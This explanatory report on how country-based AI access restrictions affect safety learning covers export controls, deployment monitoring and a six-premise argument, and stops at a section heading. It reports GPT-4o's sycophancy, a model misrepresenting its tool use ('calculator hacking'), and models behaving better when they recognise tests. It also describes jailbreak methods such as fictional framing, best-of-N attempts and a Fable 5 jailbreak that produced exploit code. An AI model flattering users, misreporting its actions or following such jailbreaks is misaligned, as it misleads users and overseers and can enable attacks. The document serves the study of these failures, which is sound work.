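# Geographic fragmentation of the AI market and its effect on safety research and learning from deployment

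## How access to AI divides by country, and the safety argument against it

The AI market is geographically fragmented when the AI systems a person may use depend on their country or nationality. Governments cause this by licensing exports and blocking foreign products, and developers cause it by leaving a country out of a launch or refusing to serve its companies. Any rule, licence term or technical block with this effect is an access restriction. One objection to such restrictions is that they can make AI less safe. A developer that excludes people loses whatever their use would have revealed about its system's faults, and engineers in one group of countries may never hear of a danger that engineers elsewhere have already dealt with.

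The AI market can be divided by country without safety standards being divided, and vice versa. Two governments could bar each other's models and still have them tested for the same dangers by the same methods. Regulators in different countries could also ask for different tests of a model that is sold everywhere. Much of the argument about fragmentation mistakenly treats evidence of one kind of division as evidence of the other.

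### Models, safeguards and testers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. Where the weights are stored matters most for access.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API) that returns only the model's answers. The provider can therefore observe what people ask, change the model, or withdraw it from a country. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the developer's involvement, so the developer cannot see how people use those copies or withdraw them. Many companies release models both ways. Baidu,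 the Chinese search company, offered ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview through its cloud service early in November 2026 and published the weights on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Chinese developers that publish weights generally keep their training data and training code private, as the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) notes.

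Developers rely on several layers of protection. One is training the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that defeats this training or another safeguard, for instance by presenting a request for a poison recipe as dialogue for a novel. Many providers also add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Tuning a classifier to catch more attacks usually also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that it blocks.

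Developers look for faults through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that engineers can fix the faults they find. Much of this happens before release. After release, developers can learn from deployment by observing real use and fixing the faults it reveals. Unlike red-team testers, most users who run into a failure are trying to get something done, not looking for faults.

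### What does not count as fragmentation

Countries can regulate AI differently without dividing access to it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the makers of general-purpose models that American federal law does not. A developer that meets those duties can sell the same model in both markets. Regulation fragments the market only where a developer responds by not offering its product, or where a regulator orders a product withdrawn.

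Controls on chips affect the supply of AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI processors to China, which limits how large a model a Chinese company can train and how many customers it can serve. These controls may well shape which models exist in China in a few years, but they do not themselves stop residents from using any chatbot already on the market.

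Staged release also keeps people out, but they can gain access by showing that they are trustworthy, whereas a geographic restriction excludes them because of their address or passport. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it admitted them from a waiting list so that it could watch for misuse as numbers grew. It could refuse a start-up in Ohio as easily as one in Jakarta. The two practices often overlap. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, it did so only for developers in the countries it supported.

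### Who closes the border, and how

A developer's home country can impose an export control, a law that requires a licence before a technology may go to foreign places or persons. For most of the history of AI, these controls applied to hardware. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce applied them directly to models and barred foreign persons from two systems made by the American developer Anthropic. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), the weekly trade bulletin of the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, listed the order in its issue of 22 June and the revocation in its issue of 6 July.

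Importing states can also restrict access. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, after the company told the regulator that European law did not apply to it. The order targeted DeepSeek's hosted chatbot, but Italians could still run the model on their own machines because DeepSeek had already published its weights. A ban by an importing state therefore tends to restrict the version of a product that the provider can observe and correct.

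Developers also refuse whole countries by their own choice. OpenAI had never offered its services in mainland China, but many Chinese programmers used them anyway, and in June 2024 the company told them that from 9 July it would block API traffic from places it did not support. Anthropic, which already refused customers located in China, went further on 5 September 2025. It began refusing any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve, wherever the customer operates. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary lost access even if all its engineers lived in Singapore. Unlike OpenAI's block, this rule depends on who owns a firm rather than where its requests come from, so a firm cannot get round it by moving.

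A milder version is to withhold one product because of local rules while selling others. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Nobody had forbidden the release, but Meta decided that the market was not worth the legal risk, at least for the time being. Other products have launched in Europe after a delay, which has different implications for a safety argument than never launching there.

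Finally, a developer can publish weights for anyone to download but exclude certain territories in the licence. The licence for HunyuanVideo, a model that the Chinese internet company Tencent released in December 2024, does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. People there can still download the file, but they lack permission to use it. The exclusion therefore mainly restricts users who care about permission, such as companies with lawyers and universities with ethics boards, and hardly affects anyone who intends to break the law.

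Licence terms can also differ between versions of one model, so a country's access can depend on the version. On 5 November 2026 Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes as the weights at the end of pre-training, before any of the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It came under Baidu's own terms, which TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), a software directory entry, lists as the ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0. The Preview version, released on 24 November, has the same architecture and further training for coding and office work. TechNode reports that Baidu put it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants rights worldwide, so a developer in Paris, London or Seoul may use the Preview even if the Base licence restricts use there.

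### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which would bring AI models under Chinese export control. It proposes 40 additions to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. China first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. The catalogue already covers some AI technology. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

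Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI and the rest cover biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary for Chinese companies by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal on the revision, lists six AI technologies whose export the ministries would prohibit and 17 whose export they would restrict by requiring a licence.

The entry restricts the core technology of large models, which consists of the weights, key intermediate checkpoints, source code, architecture designs, and methods for training and running models faster. A model falls under the entry if it meets any of three conditions.

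- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations by which engineers measure computing work.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world, at the time of export, in public evaluations of such things as overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached the computing threshold, according to estimates that the newsletter ChinaTalk cites from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size and cost of models. The largest was estimated at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. ChinaTalk traces the threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order, and from there to a US rule on exporting model weights that was issued in January 2025 and rescinded that May.

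By the same count, Chinese developers already have four models with more than two trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Several other Chinese companies have models at or near one trillion. According to The Straits Times, Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

The two measures come apart because of a design that Chinese developers favour, the mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on any one piece of text. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base shows by how much. Baidu gives it 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active at a time, and 33.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. A common approximation puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token:

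6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (3.35 × 10^13) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

That is about one thirty-fifth of the threshold. The figure would have been twenty times higher if the model had used all 280 billion parameters for every token. A count of operations therefore understates the size of such a model, so ChinaTalk considers total parameters the better guide to the Chinese frontier. However, a developer could also stay just under a limit of two trillion parameters. ERNIE 5.5 Flash is well below both thresholds.

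A model could still qualify through the rankings. The draft does not specify a ranking body, and existing ones disagree. On ChinaTalk's reading, a top-ten place on a single narrow measure might be enough, so a modest model could qualify if it had very many users or an unusually cheap training run. A developer might not know where it ranked until a table came out in the week of its release.

Under separate entries on training data, the ministries would prohibit the export of models that a developer has trained on what Chinese law calls core data and offers as a service. They would restrict the export of those trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions for important data. One applies if the data are lawfully available to the public. The other applies if the data make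 up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets further conditions, including that the model does not reproduce the data in its output. Neither exception exempts a model from the thresholds on size and rank.

#### Using a model and possessing it

Most foreign users of Chinese models would notice no change. In its own questions and answers, which the Chinese technology site reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce places hosted services outside the controls and explains that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. An answer from a server in Beijing does not count as such a movement. A set of weights on a server in Frankfurt does. For a restricted model, the draft and the ministry's answers together come to this:

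| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence needed; automatic approval available |
| Weights on other infrastructure abroad | Licence needed |
| New open-weight release | Licence needed; automatic approval available |
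| Weights already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

The automatic licences are meant to let exporters proceed as soon as they file. They would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. The ministry promises still easier terms for capacity-building and technology-sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Those terms would favour one bloc, though the ministry also says the revision targets no particular country. The practical burden on open-weight developers may be small. But they would need a licence for releases that previously required no one's consent, and the government could later stop issuing licences automatically. According to ChinaTalk, companies have a reason to release their largest models before the rule becomes final, since it would not apply to weights that are already public.

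The ministry gives safety as its reason for the draft. According to an English-language report in Global Times, its spokesperson cited technology that lets AI write and alter malicious code on its own, and warned that non-state actors who obtained it could attack critical infrastructure. The draft would prohibit the export of such technology above certain performance levels and restrict AI tools that defenders as well as attackers use to find software vulnerabilities. ChinaTalk judges the entries on frontier models and chips to be mainly about protecting intellectual property, and adds that Xi Jinping has described this protection as a matter of national security.

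Some of the listed technologies are safety tools. The fullest English summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), lists two entries on detecting "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. The ministries would restrict the export of detection systems with at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall (the share of fakes that a detector catches). They would prohibit the export of verification systems with at least 95 per cent on both measures if the purpose is to deal with risks from cross-border transfers of China's network data. Detectors below these thresholds could still be exported, as could any whose makers have published the technology. The exemption for hosted services may not help a foreign newsroom that wants to use one of the best detectors online, because the ministry gave it in answer to a question about large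 models and did not mention detectors.

#### What is in force

Only the announcement's registration requirement has taken effect. Since 16 October, exporters of any listed technology have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce beforehand, and this requirement lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses a foreign party to use it, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry may specify further cases. Exports already under way on that date are also covered. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim requirement, and interprets it as a way for Beijing to gather data before deciding what to license. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open-weight releases.

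Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering does not amount to applying for a licence, and that the technology being registered is not yet on the restricted list. Early signs suggest that the duty to register has not stopped releases. On 22 October a social media account of China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing (relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). This evidence is limited, because the account speaks for a state that wants the policy to look painless and the report covers only two companies in the first week.

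Comments on the proposed revision closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin wrote that the list of technologies and the range of activities requiring registration were unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treated the revision as a proposal.

### The safety argument in six premises

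The argument's conclusion is that dividing access to AI by country makes AI less safe on balance than it would be if the same developers also offered the same models to the excluded people, under the safeguards that apply to everybody else. "Less safe" means measurably more harm, less resistance to misuse, or slower repair of faults. The conclusion depends on all six of the argument's premises.

1. **Restrictions remove users and testers.** Because of an access restriction, some people who would have used a model, or would have tried to break it in order to report the result, do neither.

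2. **Developers make systems safer with what those people reveal.** Complaints, records of use, jailbreaks and researchers' reports reach the developer, who retrains the model, adjusts a classifier or withdraws a feature because of them.

3. **Those removed would have revealed something that the rest do not, or not in time.** A fault may appear only in a language, a profession or a legal setting that the remaining users do not share. Or the remaining users would find it eventually, but only after it had done harm.

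4. **No substitute makes up the loss.** Hired testers, automated attacks, simulated users and local partners do not together recover what the excluded people would have shown.

5. **Lessons learned in one bloc do not reach the other.** When a developer or a government institute on one side discovers a danger or a remedy, those on the other side do not learn of it, or learn too late or in too little detail to act.

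6. **The misuse that restriction prevents does not outweigh the loss.** The excluded population includes people who would have used the model to do harm. On this premise the harm they would have done is smaller than the harm that follows from the lost knowledge, once the count includes displacement, the move of users who lose access to one system to another that may be less safe or less closely watched.

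## What developers learn from deployment

The second premise is that developers use what users and testers reveal to make their systems safer. For this to work, evidence of a fault has to reach the developer, a person or program has to notice it, and the developer has to change something before the fault does much more harm. The evidence may be a rating or complaint, a pattern in stored conversations, suspicious account activity, or a report of a jailbreak. After a serious failure, a developer may also review why it missed the problem.

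### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI soon withdrew it and published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

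The fault came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone.

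OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. Some of the company's expert testers had remarked that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well on fixed sets of test questions and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

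Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it and even supported delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and its staff spent the weekend watching early use and feedback. By Sunday they had decided that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first repair came three days after the release began, and the full one about five days after.

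The review led OpenAI to announce changes to its release process. Behavioural problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a launch even when user comparisons looked good. OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy, would release some updates to volunteers first, and would list known limitations in its notes on small updates. Neither account gives a measurement of how sycophantic the model was before or after the repair.

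The case supports the premise, since within days real use exposed a fault that several kinds of testing had missed. But users' ratings had helped cause the fault, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have revealed it. People had to describe the problem in words, and staff had to take the descriptions seriously. The case also does not show that a developer needs users in any particular country. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and a fault this common would have come to light without users in France or Brazil, though a rarer one might not have.

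### Reports of jailbreaks

A jailbreak report can give the developer a way to reproduce the fault, which a thumbs-down cannot. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests.

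Eighteen days from directive to repair is fast, but Anthropic had an unusual incentive because it had withdrawn its best product from every customer. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic also says weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the repair removed little danger. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it names the models it tested.

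Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which security researchers report flaws, and said that it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it is drafting a scale to determine how urgently a developer should respond to a jailbreak. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
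- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

For the most severe class, Anthropic says it would begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

Learning from skilled testers takes far fewer people than learning from ratings. A handful of them found the Fable 5 technique within days of release, so a developer loses the most by excluding a country if skilled testers live there and cannot get access another way.

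### Summarising conversations in bulk

Most people who run into a fault never report it. The provider of a hosted model may have a record of the conversation, but its staff could not read millions of messages a day, and users would object if they tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without having people read them.

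Clio first uses a language model to summarise each conversation, for instance by stating the task that the user wanted done. It converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the similar ones. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad group such as "writing assistance" and work down to a narrow one such as dark comedies. To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models to leave personal details out of the summaries and the group titles and descriptions. It also discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information.

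To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. It identified the right category 94 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the finished descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In this mode, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts asking for search-engine keywords on a single topic. The pattern across accounts broke the rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. It also found accounts reselling access to Claude. When Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it used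 Clio to look for kinds of misuse it had not predicted, and adjusted its safeguards accordingly.

The most useful results for this premise concern Anthropic's own classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were, and compared the ratings with how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers found classifier errors in both directions. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for it in translation. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, programmers with questions loosely related to security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing the fighting strength of monsters. Few testers would have thought to try that last kind of conversation. However, the comparison treats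 the Claude model's ratings as correct, so it would not have revealed a fault that both systems overlooked.

Clio has limits that matter for a divided market. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it cannot find an isolated extreme case of misuse. Anthropic left out analysis by geography to protect privacy, so analysts cannot use Clio to see what the users of one country contributed. They can compare languages, and found, for example, that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were about elder care more often than those in other languages. In ordinary use, Clio also drops groups below a minimum size, which hides small populations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group that Clio would drop.

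Later systems have changed how privacy is protected and who can use the results. *Urania* (2025) describes a system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were missing. Clio lacks this guarantee because its protection depends on language models following instructions. To provide the guarantee, Urania works from keywords and releases only those that enough conversations share, which makes unusual problems harder to see.

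In August 2026 Anthropic renamed its system Anthropic Insights, according to an update on Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). In a pilot, Anthropic also ran analyses for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release so that it could compare use. Outside researchers can learn something from deployment too, but only from consumers' conversations and only if the developer agrees.

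### Abusive accounts and the 30-day rule

Developers also look for accounts that break their rules, and ban them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the number banned at 1.45 million between July and December 2025. This is a poor measure of how much dangerous use the company found, because its rules also restrict which countries Claude can be used from, and some of the accounts may have broken only that rule.

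Detecting misuse often requires comparing requests over time. Many business customers had zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it cannot compare it with earlier ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it ended this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days.

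*Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic stores conversations because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, and each may look like an ordinary refused request. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also consist of many small tasks that look innocent individually. Automated systems examine the stored data, and a small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation if those systems flag it. Anthropic logs every such access and deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The retention rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

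Many companies objected, particularly in regulated industries. On 19 August OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but do not see the content unless the customer shares it.

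Anthropic followed in early September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under this plan, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data there and send warnings to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to look at the data. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default minimum retention period, including for the new Fable 5.2. Eligible companies could use zero retention for internal applications until the new system was ready.

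These compromises probably preserve most of a developer's ability to catch known kinds of misuse, since a program can look for stolen passwords or weapons research wherever the data are stored. They are likely to be worse at revealing faults that nobody has yet described. A program trained to recognise cyberattacks would probably not have flagged GPT-4o's flattery, and a developer that receives only a category and a severity score cannot tell from them that its list of categories is incomplete.

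### When the product is on sale but the developer sees little

The retention dispute shows how a country could have full access to a model while the developer learns very little from its use there. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for each use of personal data and limits transfers to countries without comparable protection. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies that handle personal data above a certain volume to store it in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. These laws don't prevent a company from selling an AI model, but they can prevent an engineer in California from reading the conversation in which it failed.

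Professional rules can have the same effect within one country. Customers told Anthropic that they handled privileged legal material and drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. A developer may therefore learn as little from a bank in New York as from one in Frankfurt. The effect of data localisation depends on where the developer's monitoring software can run. If the software can run inside the country, the developer may still detect abuse there, but will find it harder to investigate an unfamiliar fault or retrain a model on the conversations.

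Developers of open-weight models see even less, since they cannot observe downloaded copies. They can read complaints on public forums and studies by outside researchers, and monitor any version they host themselves. Their fixes are also less effective, since an improved version protects only those who choose to install it.

The second premise is therefore mostly false for downloaded models, with or without a border. Restrictions can still affect what developers learn by moving users between downloaded and hosted versions. Italy's order against DeepSeek left Italians with only the downloadable version, whose use the company could not observe. China's draft export controls could have the opposite effect if they became strict in practice, because foreign users might move from downloaded weights to services that Chinese developers can monitor.

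### Releasing early in order to learn

OpenAI has cited learning from deployment as a reason to release models. In a February 2023 statement on its plans for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI generally smarter than people, the company argued for releasing increasingly powerful systems in steps. It said this would give society time to adapt and let the developer correct its mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low. In March 2025 it contrasted this policy with its caution in 2019, when it at first withheld the full GPT-2 model. It now expected AI to advance through a series of increasingly useful systems, with lessons from each applied to the next.

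OpenAI's account after the GPT-4o failure is more modest. The company says it tests extensively before launch for severe dangers it already knows about, such as help with biological weapons. It relies on real use to reveal subtler problems, such as a change in tone. It has since added a stage between testing and release in which it forecasts how often a model will misbehave, and it later compares the forecast with what happened. This approach is easier to defend than relying on the public to discover everything, but it requires the developer to know in advance which dangers are severe.

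One objection is that the public bears the harm while the developer gets the knowledge and a better product. Someone whose delusions GPT-4o encouraged on Friday gained nothing when OpenAI restored the old version on Monday. Users also had not agreed to take part in a trial. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

Defenders of gradual release can answer that some faults appear only in real use and would be worse to discover later in a more powerful system. This argument is persuasive for faults that no reasonable test would have caught, but GPT-4o's sycophancy was not clearly one of them. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, and its testers had noticed something odd. A release to informed volunteers would have addressed the complaint about consent and might have revealed the fault while exposing far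 fewer people.

The objection also affects how to judge the position of a country that receives a model late. Its residents avoid the first, most faulty version and benefit from repairs made after other people's bad experiences. For them, a delay of a few months may be safer than a simultaneous launch. But if every country waited, none would gain this advantage, and a country that never receives the model never gets the repaired version either.

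### Replaying old conversations before release

The fourth premise is that nothing can replace what developers would have learned from excluded users. One possible replacement is to predict how a model will behave in deployment before anyone uses it. OpenAI researchers published an early version of such a method in December 2025 and a much fuller version, which the company calls deployment simulation, in June 2026.

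*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a procedure that begins with a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model. The researchers strip out identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Other models then count how often each known kind occurs, and the researchers use that frequency as their forecast. If the company releases the model, they repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

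They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. Their measure of error is the ratio between the forecast rate and the real one, with the larger number on top:

error = max(forecast ÷ actual, actual ÷ forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a behavior would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual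 rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The method did best when behaviour changed substantially. In 13 comparisons, the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers finalised these forecasts before they looked at the results, but after the model's release and after improving their software. They later corrected errors in the figures used for comparison.

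Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models seem unable to tell them from real ones. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 per cent of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100 per cent of conventional test material. The automated audit would also have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, although the researchers established this only afterwards.

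OpenAI does not expect simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The company therefore presents simulation as an addition to red-teaming.

#### Whose conversations

Deployment simulation requires people to have used an earlier model. The main study drew its sample from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, developers using the API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The sample would generally omit people in countries OpenAI does not serve, and it underrepresents users in places where privacy rules or habits lead many to refuse permission.

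How much this matters depends on how much worse forecasts get when the conversations come from people unlike the model's future users. Williams and colleagues give some idea by separating two sources of error. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not reproduce the real software closely enough, for example when a model searched the web. They estimate that without this problem, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. This is encouraging, but the old and new conversations both came from ChatGPT users, only months apart.

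A harder test used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers held with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Average error rose from 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data to 2.44 with WildChat. Forecasts from the public data still identified which of two models would behave better, but only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, than for other failures. People rarely used chatbots in that way in 2023, so the old conversations contain little that would provoke such failures.

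WildChat's conversations are older than current traffic and come from different users, so these figures do not show how losing access to a country would affect a developer's forecasts. A developer could test this directly by leaving out one country's conversations, forecasting how often the model would fail there, and comparing the forecast with the real rate. OpenAI could do this with data it already holds, at least for countries it serves. For now, the WildChat results suggest that conversations from another source can give a rough estimate of how often common chatbot failures occur, but a much poorer estimate for agents.

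Simulation is therefore a partial substitute. It would help most where a developer has recently left a market and may still lawfully use the conversations from it, though it would help less as people's habits changed. In a country it has never served, the developer would have to rely on conversations from similar users elsewhere, public collections or paid testers. A developer of open-weight models with no large hosted service is in much the same position everywhere, because its competitors hold the recent conversations that give the best forecasts.

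## How losing users changes the chance of finding a failure

The third premise is that excluded users would have revealed faults that the remaining users reveal too late or not at all. If a restriction halves the number of people who use a model, that alone should make a rare fault take longer to find. It is less clear whether the fault would harm more people before it is found.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

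Suppose that a model fails in a particular way with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use has no bearing on the next. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers harmfully once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day. It will produce one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 per cent, because some days have several and others have none.

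A model with no recorded failures can still have a failure rate above zero. If its failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll use the same relation in their work with public conversations. A failure must occur in about 0.003 per cent of conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

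Developers can count only the failures that they hear about. Let r be the probability that somebody recognises a failure and reports it in a form that the developer can use. The chance of at least one recognised failure in n uses is then:

1 − (1 − rp)^n

After a period with no reports, the bound becomes 3/(rn), which is much looser when r is small. r probably varies widely between faults. Many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and complained about it, but a criminal whose jailbreak works has a strong reason not to report it.

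### Losing users at random

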